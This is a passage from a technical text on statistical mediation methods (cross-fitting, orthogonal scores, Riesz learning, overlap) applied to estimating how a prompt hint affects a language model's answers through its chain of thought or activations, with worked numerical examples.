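Farbmacher and colleagues tested both forms in simulations with 200 background variables and one yes-or-no mediator. Both forms gave estimates that were close to unbiased, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 roughly halved the spread of the estimates, as sampling theory predicts. The researchers discarded any observation whose estimated probabilities would have put a number below 0.05 in a denominator. In samples of 1,000 with weaker confounding, this removed an average of about 17 observations with the density form and about one with the classifier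 form. The results are encouraging for problems with many background variables, but one yes-or-no mediator is much easier to handle than a chain of thought.

### A numerical example

Suppose all the runs concern one question, so we can ignore W. Suppose also that half of the runs include the hint. The mediator is whether the chain argues for the hinted answer.

| | Chain argues for the hinted answer (M = 1) | Chain does not (M = 0) |
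|---|---|---|
| Probability of this chain with the hint | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of this chain without the hint | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True μ(1,M) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fitted μ(1,M) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| True density ratio | 0.25 | 4 |
| Fitted density ratio | 0.429 | 2.333 |

The true value of θ(1,0) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The plug-in estimate uses the fitted outcomes and gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

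With the true ratios, the top line of the score adds

0.8 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.2 × 4 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04,

which brings the estimate back to 0.42. The outcome regression is still wrong in both columns, but the correction removes the whole error.

The fitted ratios come from a classifier that gives a 70% chance of the hint for M = 1 and 30% for M = 0, when the true chances are 80% and 20%. The correction is then

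0.8 × 0.429 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2.333 × (−0.1) = +0.022,

and the estimate is 0.482. With both functions wrong, the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the plug-in.

But the corrected estimate improves much faster as the fits improve. The table shows what happens when every error in the fitted outcomes and ratios is halved, then halved again.

| | Error of the plug-in | Error after correction |
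|---|---|---|
| Original fits | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Errors halved | 0.02 | 0.0155 |
| Errors halved again | 0.01 | 0.0039 |

Each halving divides the plug-in's error by two and the corrected estimate's error by four. When the prompt probability is known and the same for every question, the remaining error is the average, over hinted runs, of

(fitted ratio − true ratio) × (true μ − fitted μ).

This is a product of two errors, so it is small when both are fairly small and zero when either is zero. A score with this property is called *Neyman orthogonal*, which means small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on its average.

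The error in θ(1,0) carries over to the natural effects. If θ(0,0) is 0.20 and θ(1,1) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, the true direct effect is 0.22 and the true indirect effect is 0.36. Using the estimate of 0.482 for θ(1,0) instead gives 0.282 and 0.298, which lowers the mediated share from 62% to 51%. Abécassis and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations, where their estimators almost always recovered the total effect but had errors of opposite sign in the direct and indirect effects.

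The error in this example has a predictable direction because learning algorithms often pull their predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. Here the fitted outcomes are too close together and the classifier's probabilities are too close to 50%, and the two mistakes reinforce each other. In the extreme case, where both algorithms learn nothing from the chain, the fitted ratio is 1 and the fitted outcome is the same constant for every chain. The score then averages to θ(1,1), or 0.78, and the estimated indirect effect is exactly zero. An analyst could mistake this failure of the learning algorithms for evidence that the language model's reasoning had no effect on its answers.

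### Why the functions need runs they have not seen

Using the same runs to fit the functions and to compute the scores causes a second problem. If the outcome regression is flexible enough to memorise every recorded outcome, Y − μ is zero in every hinted run. The top line of the score is then zero, and nothing corrects the regression's predictions for unhinted chains. A classifier that memorises which prompt each run had causes a similar problem, because it gives every hinted run a probability of 1 of having been hinted, and therefore a weight of zero.

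Much milder overfitting can also bias the estimate. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) constructed a case in which each fitted value moves slightly from the truth towards the recorded outcome. In one version, the shift is only 2.5% of the distance with 10,000 observations. As the sample grows, the shift shrinks, but the resulting bias, measured in standard errors, grows without limit.

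Their solution is *cross-fitting*, which fits the functions on part of the data, computes scores on the rest, and rotates the parts until every observation has a score. They combined it with Neyman orthogonal scores and called the combined method double or debiased machine learning. The procedure for the hint experiment is as follows.

1. Divide the questions at random into five folds. Keep all the runs of a question in the same fold, whichever prompt they used. If several questions share a passage, keep those together too.
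2. Set one fold aside and work only with the other four.
3. Carry out any selection or compression of the mediator that uses the outcomes or prompt versions, such as choosing the phrases that best predict the answer. Tune the learning algorithms here as well.
4. Train the classifier e(M,W). If the prompt probability is unknown, estimate that too.
5. Split the questions in the four folds into two parts. Fit μ on the hinted runs in the first part. Use it to predict outcomes for the unhinted runs in the second part, and fit ω to those predictions.
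6. Apply the fitted functions to the fold that was set aside and compute a score for every run in it.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each of the other folds.
8. Average the scores within each question and then over questions. This gives the estimate of θ(1,0).

Step 5 follows Farbmacher and colleagues, who fit μ and ω on separate data so that ω is not fitted to μ's predictions for the same runs used to fit μ. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples, probably because using more folds leaves more data for fitting the functions.

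Keeping all runs of a question in the same fold matters because they are alike. Suppose each question has ten runs and the researcher assigns individual runs to folds. About eight of the ten will be in the training data whenever the other two are scored. The regression can then learn that the model nearly always answers Mississippian on the temple-mound question, and the scores are no longer independent of the fit. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the same advice for data that follow people over time, which is to divide the data by person and keep each person's whole history together.

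Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher tests 5,000 phrases on the full dataset and keeps those related to the answer at the 5% significance level. Even if none is really related to the answer, about 250 will pass. Splitting the data into folds afterwards won't reveal the mistake, because the researcher has already used the outcomes in every fold to choose the phrases. A text representation trained beforehand on unrelated data avoids this problem, so the researcher can use it in every fold.

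To get a standard error for the direct effect, the researcher subtracts each question's score for θ(0,0) from its score for θ(1,0) and applies the usual formula for the standard error of an average to the differences. If every question has runs under both prompts, the score for θ(0,0) can be the average of its unhinted outcomes. When the fits are accurate enough, this standard error needs no adjustment for the fitting. The random division into folds adds some variation, so it helps to repeat the analysis with several divisions and report how much the estimate varies.

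Ahrens and colleagues show how much cross-fitting can matter in a simulated economic problem where the true effect is zero. They used an orthogonal score and boosted trees, a flexible learning algorithm. Without cross-fitting, the estimates were too high by 0.37 on average, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

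### How accurate the fitted functions must be

Cross-fitting does not make the fitted functions accurate. For the estimate and its confidence interval to be reliable in large samples, the errors have to satisfy a condition on their product. When the prompt probability is known, it is

(error of μ) × (error of e) = o(n^(−1/2)).

Each error is a root-mean-square error on new runs, and n is the number of independent questions. The product must shrink faster than 1/√n. Sampling error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so the bias then becomes negligible compared with the width of the confidence interval. When the prompt probability is unknown, Farbmacher and colleagues also need the product of its error with the error in μ, and the product of its error with the error in ω, to be small. In a randomised experiment, both of these products are zero because the prompt probability is known.

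The condition holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the 1/√n of a simple average. A smaller error in one function can also make up for a larger error in the other. With 10,000 questions, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. Errors of 0.05 in both functions have a product of 0.0025, and so do errors of 0.25 and 0.01. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the condition is about how the errors shrink as n grows and does not set a threshold for any one sample.

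If both errors shrink more slowly, for example at n^(−1/5), their product shrinks at n^(−2/5). The bias can then double relative to the standard error as the number of questions grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000. More data would make the interval narrower but less likely to contain the true effect.

A researcher who knows the exact density ratio does not face this problem. If the prompt probability is also known, the score has the right average for any outcome regression fitted on other folds, even a very bad one. A better regression still makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate can be very imprecise because exact ratios for whole chains can run into the millions.

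Knowing how the model generates chains also helps because, as Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser showed, correct information about the mediator's distribution can improve the best achievable precision, while information about the treatment probability cannot. A researcher who can generate many unhinted chains for each question with little compute can average μ over them and so remove most of the noise from the middle line of the score.

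### What cross-fitting leaves unchanged

Cross-fitting removes the bias from scoring runs with functions fitted to those same runs. It does not show whether the mediation formula describes a causal effect. In the earlier example with easy and obscure questions, an analyst who used cross-fitting with unlimited data but did not record difficulty would still get 0.425 instead of 0.50, with a very narrow confidence interval. The estimate would also stay biased if the mediator were a coded claim and the rest of the chain also affected the answer.

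Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser recommend a sensitivity analysis for this reason, in which the analyst assumes a certain amount of hidden confounding and recalculates the effect. In the numerical example, suppose that runs whose chain argues for the hinted answer differ from the others in some unrecorded way. With the hint in view and the chain held fixed, they would give the hinted answer 10 percentage points more often than the other runs with the same original prompt. The formula then gives a θ(1,0) of 0.48 instead of 0.42. Modest confounding can therefore bias the estimate as much as two badly fitted functions, and collecting more runs will not reduce that bias.

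Poor overlap also remains a problem. If hinted runs contain almost no chains of the kind the model writes without the hint, a few runs receive enormous weights. In theory, the basic multiply robust estimator should tolerate misspecification of the treatment model alone. But in one of Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser's simulations, that mistake gave it an average error of about 1,900, when the true value was about 211.

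Learning algorithms may also improve too slowly, as the sample grows, to meet the product condition. Ahrens and colleagues point out that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate for a function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure. They also reanalysed a study of pay on the online job platform MTurk, which used the text of job descriptions as background variables. Different reasonable algorithms led to different conclusions about how workers respond to pay. A researcher studying chains of thought should therefore report results from several algorithms, and use the predictions that cross-fitting already produces to report how well each predicts outcomes and prompt versions on the held-out folds.

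### Correcting a surrogate with a few real swaps

When running every swap would take too much compute, a researcher can combine some real swaps with recorded runs. Suppose there are 10,000 unhinted chains from an agent that works on long tasks, and the budget allows 500 swaps. The researcher can train a *surrogate*, a model that takes little compute to run and predicts the outcome of placing a given chain under the hinted prompt, and use the real swaps to correct its predictions. Ahrens and colleagues give a standard score for average treatment effects that can serve as a template, with "the researcher ran this swap" as the treatment.

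1. Use the surrogate to predict the outcome for all 10,000 chains.
2. Choose each chain for a real swap at random with a known probability q, here 0.05.
3. For each chosen chain, subtract the prediction from the real outcome and divide the difference by q.
4. Add up these corrections, divide by 10,000, and add the result to the average prediction.

Suppose the predictions average 0.47 but are 0.05 too high on average. In the chosen sample, the real outcomes will average about 0.05 below the predictions, so the corrected estimate will be about 0.42. This works however the surrogate makes its predictions, provided that the chains it is scored on were not used to train it. If the researcher wants to train it on the 500 real swaps, cross-fitting keeps training and scoring separate.

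The quality of the surrogate affects only the precision of the estimate. Let the swap outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4. Five hundred swaps with no surrogate give a standard error of about 0.018. If the surrogate's errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for the combined estimate is

√{[0.4² + (1/0.05 − 1) × 0.15²] / 10,000} ≈ 0.008.

Without a surrogate, reaching that precision would take about 2,700 swaps. A surrogate that predicts the same average value for every chain doesn't reduce that number. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.022, which is higher than with no surrogate.

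The selection has to be random. If the researcher swaps only the chains that look most suspicious, the surrogate's average error on those chains may differ from its average error on the rest. Suspicious chains can still be more likely to be selected, as long as every chain has some chance and the researcher divides each correction by that chain's probability of being selected.

Because the outcomes in this design come from real swaps, the researcher needs no density ratio and does not have to find hinted runs that happen to contain unhinted chains. With even a few hundred swaps, the combined estimate avoids the product condition and the overlap problem, which are the hardest parts of working from recorded runs. The usual doubt remains about how a model responds to a chain it would not have written under that prompt.

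## Fitting the nuisance functions when the mediator has many dimensions

A coded claim about temple mounds is a single yes-or-no value. An embedding represents the whole chain as a list of numbers, often several hundred, and the activation at one token in one layer can have 4,096. The score for θ(1,0) stays the same, but its nuisance functions are much harder to fit with these larger mediators.

The mediator's density is the hardest nuisance function to fit. If a researcher divides the range of each of the mediator's numbers into ten intervals and counts the runs in each combination, five numbers already give 100,000 combinations, so 10,000 runs leave at least 90% of them empty. Assuming a normal distribution avoids the counting, but for 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate. Small errors also add up. If each of the 4,096 numbers adds an independent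 error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the logarithm of the density ratio, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.64. An error of that size multiplies or divides a run's weight by about 1.9.

There are two ways to avoid estimating the mediator's density. One is to train a classifier, as Farbmacher and colleagues did, here to predict the prompt version from the question and the mediator. The other is to learn the weights directly.

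### Learning the weights directly

In the score, each hinted run's prediction error has a weight, α(M,W). The weights make hinted runs resemble unhinted ones, so for any function g of the chain and the question,

E[1{A=1} · α(M,W) · g(M,W)] = E[1{A=0} / p(0|W) · g(M,W)].

The left side is a weighted average over hinted runs, and the right side is an average over unhinted runs. If there is enough overlap, the Riesz representation theorem guarantees that exactly one set of weights has this property, and statisticians call the method *Riesz learning* after the theorem.

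A researcher wants a function a(M,W) that is as close as possible to α, which means minimising the average of 1{A=1} · (a − α)². Expanding the square gives a term in a², a term in −2αa, and a term in α² that doesn't depend on a and can be dropped. The middle term contains the unknown α, but the property above, with a in place of g, turns it into an average over unhinted runs. What remains is

E[1{A=1} · a(M,W)² − 2 · 1{A=0} / p(0|W) · a(M,W)].

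The researcher can compute this formula from recorded runs without estimating any density. In the earlier example, half the runs have the hint, and the chain argues for the hinted answer in 80% of hinted runs and 20% of unhinted ones. Let x be the weight for a chain that argues for the hinted answer. Hinted runs with such a chain make up 40% of the data and unhinted runs with one make up 10%, so its part of the formula is 0.4x² − 2 × (0.1/0.5)x = 0.4x² − 0.4x, which is lowest at x = 0.5. For the other kind of chain, with weight y, the formula is 0.1y² − 1.6y, which is lowest at y = 8. These two weights are the true density ratios, 0.25 and 4, divided by the prompt probability of 0.5.

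Learning the weights directly penalises errors in the weights, whereas a small error in a classifier's estimate of a chain's probability can produce a large error in the chain's weight. But squared errors in the weights can let a few runs with enormous weights dominate the fit. Any standard software can fit the classifier, while Riesz learning needs software that accepts a custom objective, which is why Liu and colleagues used neural networks.

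### Six definitions and two formulas

Liu and colleagues built a general estimator on Riesz learning. It covers natural, randomised interventional, separable and recanting-twin effects, and two further definitions, decision-theoretic and organic effects, which describe interventions on the mediator. They showed that two formulas are enough to compute all six. Let Z be an intermediate confounder, such as the rest of the chain when M is the temple-mound claim. The first formula uses three prompt versions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and works through a sequence of regressions:

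1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from A, Z, M and W. Use it to predict every run's outcome as if the prompt version were a₁.
2. Fit a second regression that predicts those predictions from A, Z and W. Set the prompt version to a₂ and predict again.
3. Fit a third regression to the new predictions, using only A and W. Set the prompt version to a₃, predict once more and average over all runs.

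If there is no intermediate confounder, the second and third steps become one, and the versions 1, 0 and 0 give θ(1,0). Natural and decision-theoretic effects come from the same expressions, so they always have the same estimate and differ only in the assumptions needed to interpret it.

Each regression gets its own correction, a weight multiplied by the regression's prediction error. Liu and colleagues learn these weights in order, because the objective for each weight contains the previous weight. An error in an early weight therefore carries over to later ones. In a randomised experiment, at least the first weight is correct, because it depends only on the known prompt probability.

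The second formula is for effects that draw Z and M separately. It averages over Z as if Z were independent of M given the prompt version and question, which would normally require estimating the density again. Liu and colleagues avoid this by shuffling Z between runs with the same prompt version and similar values of W. The shuffled Z has the same distribution as the original but is unrelated to M, so an ordinary regression can do the averaging.

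With ten hinted runs per question, a researcher could shuffle the rest of the chain among those ten and match the question exactly. If each question had only one run, the researcher would have to swap between similar questions. A chain about the Hohokam might then get the rest of a chain about the Aztecs, and the shuffled copy would no longer have the right distribution.

Cross-fitting then works as before, with every regression and weight trained on other folds. Liu and colleagues simulated data with three background variables, two intermediate confounders and two mediators, and drew 500 datasets at each sample size. For the natural effects, they removed the links that made Z an intermediate confounder. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

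| Observations | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Effect through Z but not M (recanting twins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 96.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 2,000 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 88.8% |

The estimates of the natural effects did well at every sample size. The intervals in the last column became less reliable as the sample grew, because they narrowed while the bias stayed at about −0.03 between 1,000 and 2,000 observations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the fitted functions did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

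They also applied the method to 1.77 million adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, to study how much of the link between chronic pain and opioid use disorder 11 features of pain treatment explain. Chronic pain raised the risk by 0.0131, and the path through treatment alone accounted for 0.0106 of that. The randomised interventional effects implied a total of 0.0232, so the choice of definition changed the result a great deal even with so many people.

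### Mediators with five, six and seventy dimensions

Abécassis and colleagues compared estimators on 21,600 simulated datasets with 500 to 10,000 observations and mediators of one or five dimensions. The double machine learning estimator, which combines the classifier with the corrected score, had little error with five-dimensional mediators, even when its linear models left out interactions. The product-of-coefficients estimator was inaccurate when the outcome model was misspecified. Weighting without an outcome regression gave wider intervals. Replacing the linear models with random forests biased the double machine learning estimates when the mediators were continuous.

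Cross-fitting did not improve the results in the comparative study. Abécassis and colleagues think this is probably because their simulated data were so regular. A linear model with about a dozen coefficients also has little room to memorise 1,000 observations. Cross-fitting matters much more with activations. Suppose there are 680 questions with ten runs each, and a researcher assigns the prompt labels at random. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can almost certainly still separate all 6,800 runs perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out questions would be about 50%.

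For real data, Abécassis and colleagues used brain scans from 32,498 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They reduced 611 measurements to six principal components, the combinations that capture the most variation, and acknowledged that this may have led them to underestimate the indirect effects. Reducing activations this way could cause the same problem. The directions that vary most may reflect a question's subject or the length of the chain, while the direction that carries the hint varies little. If the researcher drops that direction, the hint's effect through it is counted as direct.

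Chen, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning for High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis Using Interventional Effects*, used 70 mediators to study how far blood chemistry explains the effect of being overweight on high blood pressure in 978 Australian adolescents. They estimated that being overweight caused 12 extra cases per 100 adolescents, and that shifting all 70 measurements to the levels of adolescents who were not overweight would prevent about 7 of them. The confidence intervals for the number prevented ran from about 1 or 2 to about 12 or 13.

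Only about 5% of the adolescents had high blood pressure, or roughly 49 people, so Chen and colleagues kept the proportion of cases similar in every fold. They averaged their estimates over ten random seeds, and changing from five folds to ten made little difference. They also excluded extreme estimates, which they attributed to fits that had not converged. This stability does not establish that the estimates were accurate, because a bias from the learning algorithm would appear with every seed and any number of folds, and they had no simulation with a known answer to check against.

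### Which learners work

*DeepMed* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2022) compared neural networks in the cross-fitted score with three other learners, including the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The simulations used 10,000 observations and a single mediator. The table shows the results for one case, with nested sine functions and a true direct effect of 0.2.

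| Learner | Average error in the direct effect | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −0.007 | 95.5% |
| Gradient boosting | −0.164 | 4.0% |
| Random forest | −0.188 | 0.5% |
| Lasso | −0.375 | 0% |

All four learners used the same score, folds and data, so cross-fitting did not make up for a poor fit. The ranking of the learners also depends on the functions being fitted. In another case, the intervals from gradient boosting and random forests contained the direct effect 92% and 98% of the time. In two further cases, the neural networks also performed worse than the theory predicts, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm itself biased the fitted functions towards simpler ones.

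In the worst case, the error of the best possible learner shrinks at about n^(−s/(2s+k)), where s is roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated and k is the number of directions it depends on. With s = 2, halving the error takes eight times as much data when k = 2 and 2^2,050 times as much when k = 4,096. If all the functions are equally smooth, reliable confidence intervals require s to exceed k/2, which is more than 2,048 derivatives when k = 4,096.

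No experiment could meet that condition, so the method can work with activations only if the answer and the prompt version depend on the activation in some simpler way. Neural networks can benefit from this because k is the number of directions that matter. When Xu and colleagues added as many as 95 irrelevant background variables, penalizing the weights in the network's first layer greatly improved the estimates.

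*Debiased Causal Mediation Analysis in Ultra-High-Dimensional Settings* (2024) makes another simplifying assumption, that the outcome and every mediator are linear functions of the variables that affect them. A researcher then only needs to estimate the average mediator vector without the treatment and correct the outcome regression in that direction, rather than estimate how each background variable affects each of thousands of mediators. This is a useful baseline, but the layers after an intermediate activation are far from linear, so a linear model could miss part of the effect.

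The clearest comparison of learners on text is in *Reading Between the Lines* (Dawoud and El-Shamy, 2025), although the text there was not a mediator. The simulated data covered 2,000 freelancers whose ability and motivation affected both their earnings and whether they took a training course. Each freelancer had a profile written from templates that depended on ability. Dawoud and El-Shamy reduced the profiles' 768-dimensional embeddings to 30 components, expanded these to 65 variables, and used them to adjust for confounding. The true effect of the course on earnings was $557 a month.

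| Method | Estimated effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of averages | $1,156 | +108% |
| Adjusted without the text | $866 | +55% |
| Adjusted with the text, gradient boosting | $690 | +24% |
| Adjusted with the text, untuned neural network | $615 | +10% |

Across ten random seeds, the average bias was 23% for gradient boosting, 17% for XGBoost (another boosting program) and 8% for the neural network, whose estimates varied more. Dawoud and El-Shamy argue that trees suit embeddings poorly because each split uses one coordinate, while meaning lies along combinations of many. This explanation is plausible and fits the trouble Abécassis and colleagues had with random forests.

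The reported bias with a tuned network was only −0.86%, but better fitting is unlikely to be the whole reason. The text and the other variables together explained 86% of the variation in ability, and the templates did not depend directly on motivation, so even a perfect learner would probably have left some confounding, which other errors may have happened to cancel. The comparison between trees and networks is more useful than the final figure, although it covers only the use of embeddings as confounders. With a mediator, the classifier's odds are also used as weights, so its errors can do more damage.

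### A pretrained model for small tables

Bo and Hu (2026), in *MediPFN*, adapt TabPFN to the regressions and classifications in the cross-fitted score. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, and it predicts the labels of new rows from labelled examples without further training. A second network, trained on simulated tables with known indirect effects, predicts the likely size of the estimator's error and sets the width of the confidence interval.

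On new tables from familiar families of simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true indirect effect 94.0% of the time. Coverage was 93.0% and 91.7% for two kinds of unfamiliar simulation. Random forests with the same score had coverage of 87.8%, 85.9% and 78.1% in the same three settings. In tables built from real background variables, coverage was 94.4% with 600 rows but 88.6% with 200.

These tables had at most 1,000 rows. Bo and Hu define the method for a single mediator, although the component that prepares the inputs can accept several mediators. Their guarantee also weakens the more a new table differs from the ones they used for calibration. A table of activations would probably be very different, so a researcher would need to recalibrate the intervals on simulated tables with realistic activations.

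### How far the evidence is from a layer of activations

| Study | Dimensions of the mediator | Observations | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, simulations | 1 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, simulations | 2 | 500 to 2,000 | Yes |
| Abécassis and colleagues, simulations | 1 or 5 | 500 to 10,000 | Yes |
| Abécassis and colleagues, brain scans | 6, reduced from 611 | 32,498 | No |
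| Liu and colleagues, Medicaid | 11 | 1.77 million | No |
| Chen and colleagues, blood chemistry | 70 | 978 | No |

Among the studies in the table with a known correct answer, the largest mediator has five dimensions. One activation of 4,096 numbers has about 800 times as many, and a 200-token chain has more than 800,000 numbers in a single layer. A typical hint experiment has several hundred to a few thousand independent questions, so a larger sample does not make up for the difference. These studies support the general method for small mediators and for large ones that researchers can compress without losing the relevant information, but they offer little evidence that it works on a raw layer.

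### Choices for chains and activations

The researcher can reasonably start with simple learners, such as a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the prompt version, both with a penalty on large coefficients, and then try a small neural network. The researcher should choose the learner for each task separately, by its prediction error on held-out questions, because the best learner for the outcome may not be the best for the prompt version. Xu and colleagues found that lower prediction error generally went with better effect estimates. Choosing by the size of the estimated effect would let the researcher's expectations influence the result.

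The penalty should reflect how the information is likely to be spread across the mediator's coordinates. A lasso penalty suits a mediator in which only a few coordinates matter, such as a vector of sparse autoencoder features. A ridge penalty, which shrinks all coefficients without setting any to zero, is a better starting point for an embedding or a raw activation, where the information is usually spread across many coordinates.

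Five folds are a reasonable default. With 680 questions, five folds leave 544 for training and ten leave 612, a modest gain for twice as many fits. Repeating the analysis with at least ten random divisions of the questions is probably a better use of compute. If the estimated indirect effect ranges from 0.05 to 0.35 across divisions, an estimate from a single division would be misleading even if its confidence interval were narrow. Researchers should also report how many fits failed, since dropping extreme estimates can hide instability.

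The classifier's probabilities need checking on held-out questions. Of the runs it gives a 90% chance of having had the hint, about 90% should have had it. If not, the researcher can fit a correction on part of the training data. The weights provide a second check because, in a randomised experiment with equal numbers of hinted and unhinted runs, the density ratios should average 1 over the hinted runs. In the earlier example, the poorly fitted ratios of 0.429 and 2.333 average 0.8 × 0.429 + 0.2 × 2.333 = 0.81 instead of 1.

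Chen and colleagues divided the weights by their average to stabilise them, which is common practice. In this example, this moves the estimate from 0.482 to 0.487, slightly further from the true value of 0.42. A more revealing check is to compare features of the chain between hinted and unhinted runs after weighting. Here, 42% of the weighted hinted runs have a chain that argues for the hinted answer, but only 20% of the weighted unhinted runs do. The weights should have made these shares equal. Researchers can repeat this comparison for chain length, particular claims and the directions in the activations that best predict the answer.

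### Testing the analysis on planted data

For some of their tests, Bo and Hu combined real background variables with simulated treatments, mediators and outcomes, so they knew the true effect. A researcher studying chains can keep the real questions, prompt versions and mediators, and simulate only the outcome.

Suppose the temple-mound claim, or a similar false claim for each of the other questions, appears in 20% of unhinted chains and 70% of hinted ones. The researcher sets the probability of the hinted answer to 0.1, plus 0.2 if the prompt has the hint and 0.5 if the chain contains the claim. Then θ(0,0) = 0.20, θ(1,0) = 0.40 and θ(1,1) = 0.65, so the natural direct effect is 0.20 and the natural indirect effect is 0.25. The analysis has to recover these values from the full embedding or activation, with no indication of which claim matters.

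The researcher repeats this with perhaps 200 simulated datasets, resampling whole questions each time and keeping all copies of a question in the same fold. If the intervals have 95% coverage, the observed coverage should usually fall between about 92% and 98%. The tests should include a case with no indirect effect, one where the two effects have opposite signs, and one where the outcome depends on a direction spread across many coordinates. An analysis that finds only effects carried by a few coordinates would fail the third case.

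Planted data can show that an analysis fails on realistic mediators, including when hinted and unhinted chains hardly overlap. Passing these tests is weaker evidence that the analysis works, because the model's real answers may depend on the chain in a more complicated way than the planted ones do. A researcher who can run even a few hundred real swaps can test the analysis on the model's own behaviour by comparing the average result of the swaps with the estimate of θ(1,0) for the same questions.

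## Why activations that reveal the prompt defeat the estimator, and the remedies

To estimate θ(1,0) from recorded runs, a researcher needs hinted runs whose mediators resemble those of unhinted runs. If the mediator is a coded claim about temple mounds, such runs are easy to find, because the claim appears in some runs under each prompt. They are harder to find when the mediator is an activation, because the model computes it from the prompt. If the hint leaves a trace in the activation, a good classifier will learn to recognise it, and almost every hinted run will get a density ratio near zero.

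### What happens to the score

Let the mediator be the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 15. For each question, the model produces one activation with the hint and one without, and the two are almost never identical. Someone who knows the question can therefore compute both and see which one matches a given activation. The true e(M,W) is 1 for every hinted run and 0 for every unhinted run. The density ratio is therefore zero at every hinted activation and involves division by zero at the unhinted activations, where the comparison has to be made.

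When every hinted run has a ratio of zero, the top line of the score is zero. The rest averages μ(1,M,W) over unhinted runs, although the researcher fitted μ only to hinted runs. Suppose one coordinate of the activation lies between 8 and 12 in hinted runs and near 0 in unhinted runs. Among hinted runs, the probability of the hinted answer is 0.80 at a value of 10 and rises by 0.02 per unit. A linear regression extends this slope and predicts 0.60 at 0. A decision tree predicts about 0.76, the same as for the hinted runs with the lowest coordinate values. If θ(1,1) is 0.80, the estimated natural indirect effect is 0.20 with the regression and 0.04 with the tree. Both fit the hinted runs well, and the researcher cannot use any recorded run to choose between them.

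A better classifier only makes this easier to see. A weak one might give a hinted run a 95% chance of having had the hint, for a ratio of 0.053. With more training, the probability might rise to 99.99% and the ratio fall to 0.0001. Cross-fitting doesn't help either, because the activations of hinted runs reveal the hint in every fold.

The researcher could describe the question more coarsely, for example by its subject, and compare an unhinted activation from one question with hinted activations from others. This creates some overlap, but it brings back the bias from mixing easy and obscure questions. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the same tension in studies of people, where adjusting for more variables makes hidden confounding less likely but also makes the treatment easier to predict.

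### Small differences in many coordinates

Even with a coarse description of the question, overlap can disappear quickly as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose an activation has d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1 and with mean 0 in unhinted runs and 0.1 in hinted runs. For one coordinate with value x, the density ratio (unhinted over hinted) is exp(0.005 − 0.1x), and the mean of its square over hinted runs is exp(0.01). Because the coordinates are independent, these means multiply, so the mean squared ratio for the whole activation is exp(0.01d).

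This number determines the *effective sample size*, which is roughly how many equally weighted runs would give the same precision as the weighted ones. The formula is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). Since the ratios should average 1, the effective sample size is about the number of hinted runs divided by the mean squared ratio. The table assumes 10,000 hinted runs and 10,000 unhinted runs.

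| Coordinates | Accuracy of the best possible classifier | Mean squared ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 1.28 | about 7,800 |
| 400 | 84% | 55 | about 180 |
| 4,096 | 99.9% | 6 × 10¹⁷ | far below 1 |

An effective sample size below 1 means the average depends on activations too rare to appear in any realistic sample. With 4,096 coordinates, the largest ratio among 10,000 hinted runs would typically be about 50, and the ratios might add up to 100 when they should total about 10,000.

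The usual guarantees for cross-fitted estimators assume *strict overlap*, meaning that the probability of each prompt version stays above some fixed positive number η. D'Amour and colleagues point out that two normal distributions with equal variances and different means break this condition even in one dimension, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails. This hardly matters here with 25 coordinates, because very few runs have extreme ratios.

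For other distributions, they prove that strict overlap limits how far the averages can differ. If η is 0.1, the two prompts are equally common, and the d coordinates are independent with a variance of 1, the average difference per coordinate is at most 2.67/√d. This limit is 0.13 with 400 coordinates but 0.042 with 4,096, which rules out a difference of 0.1 in the larger case.

Real activations have correlated coordinates, and the limit is looser when most of the variation lies along a few directions. But correlation can also make overlap worse. If the hint shifts the activation by 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of only 0.02, the two groups' means are five standard deviations apart, and that direction alone gives a mean squared ratio of exp(25), or about 7 × 10¹⁰.

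### Long chains

Small differences accumulate in text too. Suppose that at each token the model chooses between two words, and the hint changes the probability of the first from 50% to 55%. The mean squared ratio for one token is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 = 1.0101, almost the same as for one coordinate in the previous example. For 300 such tokens it is about 20, so 10,000 hinted chains have an effective sample size of about 490. For 1,000 tokens it is about 23,000, and the effective sample size falls below 1.

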